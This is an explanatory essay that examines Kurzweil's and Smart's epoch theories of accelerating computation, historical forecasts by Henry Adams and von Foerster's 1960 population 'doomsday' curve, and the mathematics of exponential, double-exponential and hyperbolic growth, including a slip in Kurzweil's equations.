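# Accelerating returns and epoch theories of computation: do ever cheaper computations lead to a transhuman transition?

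## What do these theories claim?

Epoch theories of computation divide cosmic, biological and technological history into long stages, or epochs, each with its own way of storing and processing information. Typical epochs are those of atoms, genes, brains and computers. According to these theories, the epochs come faster and faster, each needs less space, time, energy and matter to compute, and the next will carry intelligence beyond biological humans.

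Ray Kurzweil and John Smart have developed the idea furthest. Kurzweil is an American inventor who was the principal developer of the first software to read print in any typeface and the first machine to read it aloud to blind people, according to Edge's *The Singularity*. In the essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) and the book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he argued that evolution and technology speed up exponentially because each stage supplies better tools for the next. The book divides history into six epochs. Smart is a futurist who founded and heads the Acceleration Studies Foundation, according to 33rd Square's *John Smart Talks Digital Twins, AI and STEM Compression* (2013). He is the main advocate of STEM compression, the idea that the most complex systems of any period use ever less space, time, energy and matter. In *The transcension hypothesis* (2012), he extrapolates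 this trend to a black-hole-like end.

### Four claims in one argument

Kurzweil and Smart share an argument with four parts, and each part could be true while the others were false:

1. History falls into epochs.
2. The epochs arrive faster and faster.
3. Each epoch computes with fewer physical resources than the one before.
4. A transhuman transition comes next: most intelligence stops being biological, through merger with machines or succession by them.

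The claim that history falls into epochs is a claim about classification. Anyone can divide a long record into stages, so the question is whether the divisions mark real changes in how matter stores information, such as when cells began storing it in DNA, or merely suit the author's argument.

The acceleration claim is that major changes have taken less and less time. Kurzweil gives billions of years for the first living cells, tens of millions for the great changes of the Cambrian period (when most animal groups appeared), hundreds of thousands for *Homo sapiens*, and only a few years for a major change of technology around the year 2000. Testing whether this pattern reflects a law or the choice of events requires a list of milestones drawn up by someone else. Testing the resource claim requires measurements in joules, seconds, litres and grams. The transhuman transition is a forecast, so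 no past measurement can settle it directly.

Evidence for one of these claims is therefore not evidence for the others. The falling price of computer chips is evidence about machines over a century or so, but not about whether the gap between the first cells and the first animals lies on the same curve. Steam power spread quickly and changed a great deal without computing anything, so milestones can come closer together even when computation isn't getting cheaper.

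The transhuman transition could happen without acceleration. In *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2009), Anders Sandberg, then at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, describes a "linear takeover" in which human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence rises by the same small amount every year until it passes the human level. Observers would probably find the takeover sudden, because people notice differences near the human level far more readily than differences well below it. Sandberg also thinks that data on the historical rate of change probably can't support or refute the idea that smart machines would rapidly build smarter ones.

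Some scholars accept only part of these theories. Amnon Eden of the Sapience Project, a think tank in London, reports in *The Singularity Controversy* (2016) that the physicist Eric Chaisson accepts both acceleration and the coming of superhuman intelligence. But Chaisson denies that superhuman intelligence would be a break in history, because he sees no reason to rank it above earlier gains in complexity on a cosmic scale. Eden also distinguishes two outcomes that readers tend to confuse. Machines could surpass humanity, which many authors consider a grave danger, or people could become superhuman by merging with their technology, an outcome that Kurzweil forecasts and its advocates mostly welcome.

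### What "faster and faster" can mean

Several kinds of growth could be called "accelerating returns", and they lead to very different futures. The starting values in the series below are arbitrary, so only the shape of each series matters.

| Growth | Rule | Values at successive steps | Infinite at a finite date? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Add 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | No |
| Exponential | Double | 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 | No |
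| Double exponential | Square the last value | 2, 4, 16, 256, 65,536 | No |
| Hyperbolic | Divide 60 by the steps left until a fixed date | 10, 12, 15, 20, 30, 60 | Yes, one step after the 60 |
| S-shaped (logistic) | Nearly triple at first, then slow towards a limit of 100 | 1, 4, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90, 96, 99 | No |

The linear series is there for comparison, since it doesn't accelerate. The double exponential eventually outgrows every exponential, but it has a finite value on every date. The hyperbolic series grows without limit as it approaches its final date. It has reached only 60 when the double exponential is already in the billions, but it stands at 600 a tenth of a step before the final date and at 6,000 a hundredth of a step before.

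The strength of the feedback decides between these outcomes. Suppose a quantity x, say the stock of technical knowledge, helps to produce more of itself, so that its growth per unit of time equals x raised to some power. In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003) the roboticist Hans Moravec worked through the cases. A power of exactly 1 gives an ordinary exponential. Any power above 1, however slightly, gives infinity at a finite date. If the power is (n+1)/n and x starts at 1, the solution is

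x(t) = (n / (n − t))ⁿ

which becomes infinite at t = n. With a power of 1.01, n is 100. After one unit of time this curve stands at about 2.73, where the true exponential stands at about 2.72, and few real measurements could tell the two apart. Yet the first curve ends at t = 100 and the second never ends.

Double exponential growth is close to the border between growth that stays finite and growth that reaches infinity in a finite time. It occurs when x grows at the rate x(1 + log x), where the logarithm makes the feedback only a little stronger than proportional. Moravec found that squaring the logarithm is enough to make x infinite in a finite time again. He had met the same difficulty in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), which assumes that computers alone produce the knowledge that speeds up computers. The resulting curve is hyperbolic, though he remarked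 that for a while it "might be mistaken for exponential".

Kurzweil holds that computing power per dollar follows a double exponential, with a doubling time that itself gets shorter, and that growth rates remain finite even when they look vertical to people living through them. Almost no one expects a real quantity to become infinite. Sandberg treats an infinity in a growth equation as a warning that the equation will stop applying before the date when it gives an infinite value, because some omitted factor starts to matter or a different kind of growth takes over. His example is world population, which several authors found fitted a hyperbola well but which has not followed one since about 1970.

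S-shaped growth causes trouble of another sort. Its standard equation makes growth proportional both to the present value X and to the room left below a limit K:

dX/dt = r(K − X)X

While X is small, the room left hardly changes, so the curve is very nearly exponential. Someone with only the first three values in the table, measured with ordinary error, can't tell whether the ceiling is 100 or a million. Sandberg gives one reason to expect at least a limit on the growth rate. Even if a civilisation spread through space at the speed of light, the volume it could reach would grow only with the cube of time, and an exponential eventually overtakes any cube. Growth that consumes matter must therefore slow eventually, but it is less clear whether growth in knowledge must.

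### Why an exponential curve has no knee

Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that information technology was beginning to reach the "knee of the curve", the stage at which an exponential trend becomes noticeable, shortly before it becomes explosive. He illustrated this with a graph that has the bend labeled.

The bend in the curve comes from the scale of the chart. When the doubling series is plotted for ten steps, with a vertical axis that runs up to 1,024, the line looks flat until about step 7 and then climbs. When it is plotted for twenty steps, with an axis up to 1,048,576, the part that looked explosive is flat and the climb starts at about step 17. Moving ten steps along the series multiplies every value by 1,024, so a later stretch of the curve is an exact copy of an earlier one with new labels on the axis. People in any decade who scale the chart to their own day will see a flat past and a steep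 present. On a logarithmic axis, where each mark stands for ten times the one below, the same series is a straight line.

An exponential curve has no turning point, but a date on it can still be special if that is when the growth reaches some outside threshold. In a parable that Kurzweil tells, lily pads double in number every few days and cover less than 1 per cent of a lake when its owner leaves for a holiday. Seven doublings later they cover the whole lake and the fish are dead. The size of the lake determines when this happens. For computers, the equivalent of the lake's size would have to be something like the capacity of a human brain. One would need a separate argument to estimate that capacity and another to show that passing it matters.

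### What counts as a computation

A claim about resources per computation needs a unit. In the everyday engineering sense, a computation is a step in which a device turns symbols into other symbols by a fixed rule, for example by adding or comparing two numbers. Kurzweil counts instructions per second per $1,000, adjusted for inflation, and plotted 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century on that scale.

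Instructions differ in how much work they do, though. One processor can multiply two numbers with a single instruction, while another that lacks a multiplication circuit needs a long series of additions and shifts. The second processor can run more instructions per second and still take longer to finish.

Precision is a worse problem, because it changes the work inside each operation. A number stored in 8 bits (binary digits) can take 256 different values, and one stored in 64 bits can take about 18 billion billion. Longer numbers take more work to multiply. In long multiplication on paper, two two-digit numbers need four small products, and two eight-digit numbers need sixty-four. A chip designer who uses short numbers can therefore get many more operations per second from the same silicon. This helps neural networks, which often tolerate rough arithmetic, but may not help a scientific simulation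 that needs long numbers. If a historical series drifts from long numbers to short ones, its headline figure mixes the effect of cheaper computation with that of smaller computations, without showing how much each contributes.

Only computers execute instructions that can be counted. Kurzweil describes the human brain as having about a hundred trillion connections that work at once, each several million times slower than an electronic circuit. To plot the brain on the same chart as a processor, someone must first decide how many arithmetic operations a signal across one connection counts as.

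Epoch theories go back further still. Smart's list of systems, as 33rd Square gives it, runs from galaxies and stars through habitable planets and living things to technology. A galaxy computes only in a much broader sense, in which any physical change of state processes information. This sense lets one trend cover all of cosmic history, but it makes the trend very hard to measure, because a star, a cell and a graphics chip have no operation in common. Authors often track other quantities instead, and these do not necessarily rise together. Eden lists intelligence, computations per second per dollar, economic growth, total output and Chaisson's energy rate density (the energy that flows through each gram of a system per second) among the quantities that various writers claim are accelerating.

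### Three meanings of "singularity"

Many of these writers call the coming transition the singularity, but not all mean the same thing by it. Sandberg counted nine meanings in the literature, with three main groups among them. Eliezer Yudkowsky had distinguished the same three in a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), with a modest and a strong version of each.

Accelerating change is the meaning closest to epoch theories, and Yudkowsky names both Kurzweil and Smart as advocates. In the modest version, technology speeds up its own development, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. In the strong version, the curves are also smooth enough to date future inventions, including artificial intelligence, "with fair precision".

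The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine able to surpass any human at every intellectual task could design better machines, which could in turn design still better ones. This feedback loop, called an intelligence explosion, does not require a long historical trend and need not follow a smooth curve. More recently, Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes a loop that runs on better software alone, one that also needs better chip technology, and a full version in which AI improves chip production as well.

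The third meaning is a horizon beyond which people cannot predict the future. In the essay *What is the Singularity?* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge argued that superhuman intelligence would end the human era, and that no current model of reality is good enough to predict what would follow. Yudkowsky's example is the chess computer Deep Blue, whose moves a person could predict only by playing at its level.

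The three ideas support each other in their modest versions, as Yudkowsky points out, but their strong versions tend to conflict. Anyone who describes the year 2099 by extending today's hardware trend past the arrival of smarter-than-human machines assumes that the future remains predictable, which contradicts the strong horizon thesis. They also assume that progress keeps its old pace once those machines take over research, which contradicts the strong form of the intelligence explosion. Both objections apply to Kurzweil, who forecasts that by the end of this century the nonbiological part of human intelligence will be trillions of trillions of times more powerful than unaided human intelligence.

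He replies to the horizon objection that people can reason abstractly well enough to say meaningful things about life after the singularity. He uses the word to mean a stretch of a finite curve that has no mathematical break but is too steep for unenhanced humans to follow. He argues that people who had merged with their machines could still keep up.

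## Who first predicted accelerating epochs, and what happened on their dates?

The American historian Henry Adams described an accelerating series of epochs, with an end date, almost a century before Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*. He put the end in 1921 or in about 2025, depending on one assumption. In 1960 three researchers at the University of Illinois fitted world population to a curve that becomes infinite on 13 November 2026. All these dates have now passed.

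### Henry Adams's law of squares

Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, count Henry Adams as an overlooked forerunner of the singularity writers. In 1904 Adams derived a "Law of Acceleration" for technology in general from the rate at which coal output was doubling. He extended the law to human thought in a 1909 essay, "The Rule of Phase Applied to History", which was published after his death in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma* (1919). Adams thought that the human mind passed from one phase to another, as water does when it changes from ice to liquid to steam.

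He defined each phase by the kind of force through which people understood the world. In the religious phase, which lasted many thousands of years, they thought in terms of fetishes and gods. The mechanical phase began in about 1600 with Galileo, Bacon and Descartes. An electric phase would follow, and then an "ethereal" one in which thought dealt only with itself, as pure mathematics and metaphysics.

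Adams estimated that the power available to society grew a thousandfold between 1800 and 1900, or about ten doublings. No law of motion seemed extreme enough to him to describe this growth, not even the path of a comet that swung around the sun in a few hours in 1843. He therefore borrowed a "law of squares" from electricity, in which the average speed of thought in each phase is the square of its speed in the phase before. His example runs 6, 36, 1,296, and the next term would be about 1.7 million. This series is a double exponential, so every term is finite, although Adams called the last jump "a straight line to infinity".

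To get dates, he applied the rule in reverse, so that each phase's length in years is the square root of the previous phase's length. A mechanical phase of 300 years therefore implies a religious phase of 90,000 years before it, and also determines the length of every later phase.

| Phase | If the mechanical phase ended in 1900 | If it ended in 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical | 300 years, from 1600 | 400 years, from 1600 |
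| Electric | √300, about 17.5 years by Adams's rounding, to 1917 | √400 = 20 years, to 2020 |
| Ethereal | √17.5, about 4 years, to 1921 | √20, about 4.5 years, to about 2025 |

The extra century moves the end date by more than a hundred years. Adams called its effect negligible, which is true only of the length of the last phase. He also remarked that a physicist might end the mechanical phase in about 1870, when the dynamo turned society towards electricity. The rule would then end the whole series in about 1890, well before he wrote the essay.

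A worse defect is that the predicted date depends on the unit of time. Three hundred years is 30 decades, and the square root of 30 is about 5.5, so the next phase lasts 5.5 decades, or 55 years. The one after that lasts 23 years, and the series ends in 1978. If we count the same 300 years in months, the series ends in 1905. A real regularity in history can't depend on whether we count in months or decades. A rule that made each phase a tenth as long as the last would not have this problem, because a ratio is the same in any unit.

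The rule itself would continue the series forever. Repeated square roots approach 1, so after the phase of about four years, the next phases would last 2.0, 1.4 and 1.2 years, and all later ones would last slightly longer than a year. The series stops in 1921 only because Adams listed no further phase.

It is hard to say what should have happened on Adams's dates. He suggested that thought might subside into an "indefinitely long stationary period", or that people might gain control of cosmic forces, and he left it to physicists to find the right formula. No recognisable limit of thought arrived in 1921, and by then physicists were giving up the ether, after which he had named his last phase. The 2025 date is no better a test, since almost any state of the world could count as one of his two outcomes. Later authors share his method of naming stages, finding a rule by which they shorten, and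 extending that rule to a date.

### The population curve of 1960

Heinz von Foerster was an Austrian-American physicist and a leader in cybernetics, the study of systems that regulate themselves. In November 1960 he and two students, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, published "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" in the journal *Science*. They studied the number of people, which is much easier to check than the speed of thought.

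Biologists usually assumed that crowding slows a population's growth, which produces an S-shaped curve. Von Foerster and his co-authors argued that people differ from fruit flies because they communicate and form coalitions. A larger population may then be better at producing food and fighting disease, so that growth per head rises with the number of heads. In symbols, with N for population,

dN/dt = a · N^(1 + 1/k)

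where a and k are constants. The power of N is above 1, so the solution reaches infinity at a finite date t₀:

N(t) = K / (t₀ − t)^k

Von Foerster and his colleagues fitted this formula to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. They obtained K = 179 billion, k = 0.99 and t₀ = 2026.87, give or take 5.5 years. The fit was too imprecise to identify a particular day, and 13 November was von Foerster's birthday.

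For the start of 1960, the time left is 66.87 years. Raising that to the power 0.99 gives 64.1, and dividing 179 billion by 64.1 gives 2.79 billion people. For the start of 2020, the time left is 6.87 years, and the same calculation gives 26.6 billion. The real populations below are rounded estimates.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Real population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
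| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |
| 2024 | 63 | 8.2 |

The formula underestimated the population for decades, then greatly overestimated it. Demographers dismissed it at once. Two years later, Harold Dorn wrote in *Science* that it would set a record "for the short length of time required to demonstrate its unreliability" (quoted in The Week's *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday*, 2026). Yet the economist Javier Birchenall finds that it was more accurate than conventional projections, which kept underestimating growth in the 1960s and 1970s, according to Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026). The historian Alan MacEachern writes in SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026) that the population began to fall below the formula's curve around 1993, halfway to the predicted doomsday.

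The growth rate had peaked thirty years earlier, at about 2.3 per cent a year in 1963, according to International Business Times UK's *End of the World Prediction*. The formula required only about 1.6 per cent that year, so the population could get ahead of the formula's prediction. But the required rate rose to 2.3 per cent by 1984 and more than 14 per cent by 2020, while the real rate declined. The population stayed ahead of the prediction until the 1990s, so the total seemed to support the theory long after growth had stopped accelerating.

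The mechanism failed because fertility fell. The model was based on the assumption that a society better able to support children would keep having more of them. International Business Times UK attributes the fall to easier access to contraception, more education and paid work for women, the growth of cities and changes in what families wanted.

The formula also conflicted with a biological limit. Each doubling takes about half of the time left before doomsday, so the doublings after 1960 should take roughly 34 years, then 17, then 8. According to The Week, demographers objected that a population can't double in less than the nine months a pregnancy lasts. The formula's doubling time falls below nine months in the spring of 2025, when it gives a population of about 120 billion, so it had to fail before its end date even if nobody ever chose to have a smaller family.

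Von Foerster's population curve probably held for a few centuries rather than the two thousand years he claimed. The demographer Dalkhat Ediev finds extraordinarily good agreement from 1600 to about the middle of the twentieth century, according to Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht*. In *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, the physicist Victor Yakovenko refitted the data from 10,000 BCE to 2023 and found slow exponential growth at first, then a hyperbola only from around 1700, which pointed to infinity in 2030. Birchenall adds that someone in 200 BCE who extended the trend since the start of farming would have expected today's population by the year 1000.

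The subtitle of von Foerster's paper predicts an infinite population if growth keeps to its pattern of the past two thousand years, and Time (1960) reported that he did not really expect this to happen. He had trained as a magician, MacEachern notes in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, and he never admitted his doubt in print. He and his co-authors wanted people to cut the birth rate to about half, and it is now slightly less than half of what it was in 1960. It was always doubtful that growth would keep to its past pattern, and neither the curve's close fit to the past nor its thirty years of good results showed that the conditions behind it would last.

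The prediction failed. On 13 November 2026, the population was still about eight billion, and the United Nations (2024) expects it to peak at around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. Hyperbolas are still used for such predictions. In *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution*, Heylighen applies one to innovation instead of population and gets a singularity at around 2040.

### From Teilhard's Omega Point to Vinge's range of dates

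In *The Phenomenon of Man* (1955), the French Jesuit and palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin argued that matter forms ever more complex arrangements and that consciousness deepens as complexity grows. In his account, life spread over the Earth, followed by a layer of thought he called the noosphere. He expected minds to converge in a final unity, the Omega Point, which had a religious meaning for him, but he gave no date for it. He also did not quantify complexity, so his scheme has no numbers to fit a curve to. It still strongly resembles Kurzweil's, since both treat the growth of mind as the main direction of cosmic history, and Fisher and Severini mention a possible direct link between the two traditions.

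The word "singularity" came from a conversation between the mathematician John von Neumann and his colleague Stanislaw Ulam. In a 1958 tribute to von Neumann, who had died the year before, Ulam recalled discussing with him how accelerating technology seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on as before. Ulam reported no rate, cause or date. Later writers adopted this mathematical term for a break in history and inherited its ambiguity about whether anything really becomes infinite.

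I. J. Good added a cause in 1965, the intelligence explosion. He thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build a machine capable of starting one within the twentieth century, but nobody did.

From the 1970s, and most fully in *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec extended Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, back to older kinds of calculating machine and forward to the capacity of a brain. He estimated that capacity at about ten trillion calculations a second, by working out what a computer needs to match the retina and scaling up to the whole brain. His work also made it possible to plot one of the oldest ideas in this tradition, the designer Buckminster Fuller's "ephemeralization", or doing ever more with less. Moravec expected supercomputers to reach that speed before 2010, which they did, and robots to begin to succeed humanity between about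 2030 and 2040.

Vinge combined the hardware trend with Good's intelligence explosion. In 1983 he published what Fisher and Severini call the first statement that a technological singularity was inevitable, and he claimed to be more certain that it would happen than of how. In his 1993 essay he wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. No singularity came before 2005, and 2030 is still ahead. His 25-year window is much easier to hit than Adams's date of 1921, but it still has an end date.

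Vinge's 1993 essay added the argument that superhuman machines would bring such an advantage that no government or company could risk letting a rival build them first. If he was right, a laboratory that slows down while its rivals carry on may lose a great deal. This is an important difference from population growth, which stopped following the hyperbola because hundreds of millions of couples had fewer children, and none of them lost anything when their neighbours had more. But a strong motive to continue doesn't guarantee that the next doubling of computing power will be possible or affordable.

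## How does Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns work?

Kurzweil argues that the stages of history grow shorter because each one supplies better tools for the next, and he applies this idea to everything from the first atoms to computer chips. Henry Adams had earlier proposed a rule for this shortening but gave no reason for it. For computing, Kurzweil also put his idea into equations, so readers can check how much of his forecast follows from the idea and how much from added assumptions.

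### The six epochs

Kurzweil (2005), in *The Six Epochs*, divides the history of the universe by what stores information in it. The last two epochs are forecasts.

| Epoch | What stores information | How the next epoch begins |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Physics and chemistry | The structure of atoms and molecules | Carbon compounds become complex enough to copy themselves |
| 2. Biology and DNA | DNA | Evolution produces animals with nervous systems |
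| 3. Brains | Patterns in networks of nerve cells | One species combines abstract thought with an opposable thumb |
| 4. Technology | Designs of hardware and software | Technology masters the methods of biology, including human intelligence |
| 5. Merger of technology and human intelligence | Brains and machines combined | Mostly nonbiological intelligence spreads beyond the Earth |
| 6. The universe wakes up | Matter and energy everywhere, rearranged for computing | |

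Kurzweil calls the link between epochs "indirection". Evolution creates a capability and then uses it to develop the next, as when natural selection produced the brains that designed computers. Progress through a new medium can be far quicker. By his estimate, the most advanced mammals added about one cubic inch of brain every hundred thousand years, a gain of roughly 1 per cent for a brain the size of ours. Computers, he wrote, were doubling their capacity every year.

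Each of the first four epochs has its own storage medium, but the fifth combines two existing media and the sixth is mainly about how far intelligence spreads. The three past changes of medium are therefore imperfect precedents for the two forecast steps. It is also unclear when the fourth epoch began. Stone tools are more than two million years old, but they store very little information outside their maker's head. Writing, which does, is only about five thousand years old. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil counts everything "from papyrus to hard drives" as storage of this epoch.

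### Better tools, more money, new paradigms

*Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)* (Kurzweil, 2004) gives the fullest account of the mechanism in words, starting with tools. Engineers designed the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand. By 2004, they designed new computers on existing ones, which worked out many of the details, and automated factories built the machines. DNA had a similar effect in biology because it recorded successful designs that evolution could build on in new experiments.

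Success then attracts resources. According to Kurzweil, the computer industry grew from a handful of projects in the 1940s to more than a trillion dollars in annual revenue by 2005. He argues that this growing effort adds a second level of acceleration, so that the rate of exponential growth itself rises.

But no single method can improve forever, and each paradigm follows an S-curve. As a paradigm levels off, research money moves to possible successors, one of which usually already has a small market. In the 1950s, engineers shrank vacuum tubes until they couldn't make them any smaller and still maintain a vacuum. By about 1960, transistors had a strong market in portable radios, and they replaced vacuum tubes in computers too. Each new paradigm starts a new S-curve, and the long exponential trend consists of these curves joined end to end.

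Kurzweil counts five paradigms in computing:

1. electromechanical calculators, such as the machines that processed the 1890 United States census
2. relays (switches worked by electromagnets), which British codebreakers used in the Second World War
3. vacuum tubes, as in the computer with which the broadcaster CBS predicted Eisenhower's election
4. separate transistors, as in the computers of the first space launches
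5. integrated circuits, which put many transistors on one chip

Moore's law describes only the fifth of Kurzweil's paradigms of computing. In 2001 he expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to follow as the sixth paradigm.

A chain of S-curves doesn't have to add up to an exponential. If each paradigm makes computing a thousand times cheaper and lasts twenty years, the long-run trend is roughly exponential. If each lasts twice as long as the one before, the trend slows down. If the first lasts twenty years and each later one lasts half as long as the one before, the whole infinite series fits into forty years, and the trend is hyperbolic. François Meyer and Jacques Vallee argued in 1975 that technologies in many fields, including power, speed and typesetting, had followed a hyperbolic path made of smaller S-curves, as Sandberg reports. Kurzweil's law therefore depends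 on new paradigms arriving on a particular schedule, which the S-curves don't determine.

They don't guarantee a successor either. Kurzweil points out that computing has changed paradigm four times, but he chose computing as his example after each old paradigm had already been replaced. Passenger aircraft went from propellers to jets, and then to the supersonic Concorde, which entered service in 1976. Concorde stopped flying in 2003 without a successor, and passengers went back to slower aircraft. In a model of city growth that Sandberg reviews, this kind of failure leads to collapse. A city outgrows its resources unless an innovation raises the limit, and each innovation postpones the collapse for less time than the last.

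Kurzweil answers the general worry about limits by arguing that evolution has two resources that rabbits in a new habitat lack. One is the variety of its surroundings, which supplies new options. In biology these come from mutations, and in technology they come from human ingenuity and changing markets. The other resource is the "order" that the process has already built up, meaning information that fits a purpose, such as survival for an animal or profit for a program that trades shares. Doubling the length of a data file adds no order, while a simpler scientific theory may have more order than a complicated one. Kurzweil offers no unit for order, so nobody can measure whether it grows exponentially. His claim becomes testable only when he turns to measurable quantities such as calculations per dollar.

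### Twenty thousand years of progress in a century

Kurzweil says the pace of paradigm shifts doubles every decade. He concludes that progress in the twenty-first century will equal roughly 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000.

To check this, let the rate in 2000 be one year of progress per calendar year. It is then 2 in 2010, 4 in 2020 and 1,024 in 2100. If we count each decade at the rate it reaches in its last year, the total is

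10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years

This is too high, because progress runs more slowly for most of each decade. Adding it up continuously gives

∫₀¹⁰⁰ 2^(t/10) dt = (10 / ln 2) × (2¹⁰ − 1) ≈ 14,800 years

Closing rates also reproduce two of Kurzweil's other figures. He says that a century of progress will take only 25 years. At closing rates, the first decade yields 20 years of progress, the second 40, and half of the third another 40, for a total of 100. With continuous addition, it takes about 30 years. He also says that the twentieth century's progress equals about 20 years at the rate of 2000. Closing rates give 19.98 years, and continuous addition gives 14.4. His claim that this century will bring about a thousand times as much progress as the last fits both methods, which give a ratio of 1,024.

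The doubling time matters far more than the method of addition. If the rate doubled every twenty years instead of every ten, the century would bring about 900 years of progress, not 14,800. Kurzweil's own history also doesn't fit a doubling in every decade of the twentieth century. If the rate had doubled that often, the pace in 1900 would have been about a thousandth of the pace in 2000, and a paradigm shift that took five years in 2000 would have taken about 5,000 years in 1900. Yet Kurzweil writes that in the year 1000 such shifts took only a century or two.

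Kurzweil's assumption that the rate of progress doubles every decade doesn't imply infinite progress by a fixed date, though his wording invites that objection. In the 2005 book, he says that the next twenty years' worth of progress will take fourteen years, and the same amount again only seven. The historian Michael Bess, in *Appendix L*, continues the halving and finds that the reasoning "quickly veers into the absurd". An endless series of halvings would add up to 28 years, with infinite progress by 2028. But if the rate doubles every decade, successive portions of twenty years' progress take about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years, and the total of such a series grows without limit.

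### The equations and a slip in them

For computing, Kurzweil gave a model with two quantities. V is computing power per dollar, and W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumed that computing power is proportional to knowledge, and that computers add to knowledge in proportion to their power:

V = C₁W

W = C₂ ∫ V dt, or in other words dW/dt = C₂V

C₁ and C₂ are constants. Putting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = C₁C₂W, so knowledge grows in proportion to itself. The solution is an ordinary exponential,

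W = W₀ e^(C₁C₂t)

where W₀ is the knowledge that exists at the start. The 2001 essay leaves W₀ out and begins the integral at zero. Taken literally, that means no knowledge, hence no computing power, hence no knowledge ever. Kurzweil (2005), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, an appendix to the 2005 book, restores the missing term.

Kurzweil's data, however, showed a shrinking doubling time: about three years early in the twentieth century, two in the middle and one at the end. He therefore added spending on computation, N, and let it grow exponentially at a rate k. If we measure spending in units of its starting value, then

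N = e^(kt)

dW/dt = C₁C₂ e^(kt) W

To solve this, divide both sides by W, which leaves the growth rate of knowledge on the left, and add up over time:

W = W₀ exp[ (C₁C₂ / k)(e^(kt) − 1) ]

This is a true double exponential, because the exponent contains an exponential. In 2001, however, Kurzweil printed a different answer:

V = Ca × (Cb^(Cc × t))^(Cd × t)

Raising a power to a power multiplies the exponents, so the expression equals Ca × Cb^(Cc × Cd × t²). Although it looks like one exponential on top of another, its exponent grows only as the square of time. The growth rate therefore rises by the same amount every year, whereas in the correct solution it rises by the same percentage. The table compares two simple examples by how many times W has doubled since the start.

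| Step | Doublings with an exponent of t² | Doublings with a double exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 9 | 7 |
| 4 | 16 | 15 |
| 6 | 36 | 63 |
| 8 | 64 | 255 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,023 |

The two curves stay close for the first four steps, so a fairly short run of noisy data could fit either. By the tenth step, the exp(Ct²) curve has doubled a hundred times and the double exponential more than a thousand times. Kurzweil gave the correct solution in the 2005 appendix, but Sandberg's 2009 review repeated the earlier error, giving the solution as exp(Ct²) and calling it double exponential.

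### The curve he fitted to the data

The dates in the 2001 essay don't depend on the slip, because Kurzweil took them from a separate formula that he fitted to the twentieth-century machines. It gives calculations per second for $1,000 as

10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

This formula is a genuine double exponential. The doubling times below follow from its slope.

| Year | Calculations per second per $1,000 | Doubling time |
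|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.00001 | 4.1 years |
| 1950 | 1.2 | 2.2 years |
| 2000 | 2.5 billion | 1.2 years |
| 2023 | 10¹⁶ | 11 months |
| 2050 | 4 × 10²⁶ | 8 months |

The three numbers in the formula don't come from the model and have no obvious physical meaning. Far enough into the past, the formula levels off at one calculation every 3,000 years for $1,000. It describes the data without explaining why they look that way, and it doesn't show whether later machines stayed on the curve.

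From 2000 onwards, Kurzweil's figures also count a different kind of calculation, the simple ones used in neural networks, which he considered at least a hundred times cheaper than ordinary ones. He estimated that this change was equivalent to about six years of progress. He put a human brain at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, which by his formula $1,000 would buy in 2023. If the brain needed ten times as many, the date would be only about three years later, because the curve is so steep by then.

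The formula doesn't fit the model well. In the model, the growth rate of computing power is proportional to spending. In the formula, the growth rate rises 3.4-fold in a century, or about 1.2 per cent a year, so spending should have risen equally slowly and roughly doubled between 1945 and 2005. But in Kurzweil's own account, spending grew from a handful of projects to a trillion-dollar industry, which would be a ten-thousandfold increase even if the early projects had cost $100 million a year. The growth rate rose far less than that. Either the extra money mostly went on things other than improving computers, or each further improvement cost much more than the last, and the model includes neither effect.

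### How strongly does knowledge feed on itself?

In his verbal account, Kurzweil says that spending grows because computing has become more effective. In his equations, spending grows at a fixed rate whatever happens to computing. Sandberg asks why it shouldn't depend on knowledge, since a more knowledgeable economy would presumably have more to spend. If spending is proportional to knowledge, the equation becomes

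dW/dt = cW²

where c is a constant, and W becomes infinite at a finite date. Moravec had found much the same in 1999, when he let both the number of computers and the power of each one rise with knowledge. So the feedback that Kurzweil describes in words leads to a hyperbola, and he gets a double exponential only by leaving part of it out.

A more general version replaces the square with any power a:

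dW/dt = cW^a

Each doubling of W then takes 2^(1−a) times as long as the one before. This agrees with Moravec's results for a of 1 or more, and also covers a below 1, where each doubling takes longer than the last. The values below start from W = 1 with c = 1.

| Time | a = 0.9 | a = 1 | a = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| 5 | 58 | 148 | 1,024 |
| 9 | 613 | 8,103 | 10 billion |
| 10 | 1,024 | 22,026 | infinite |

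Nobody has measured *a* for all of computing to within a tenth, and there are good reasons to expect a value either above or below 1.

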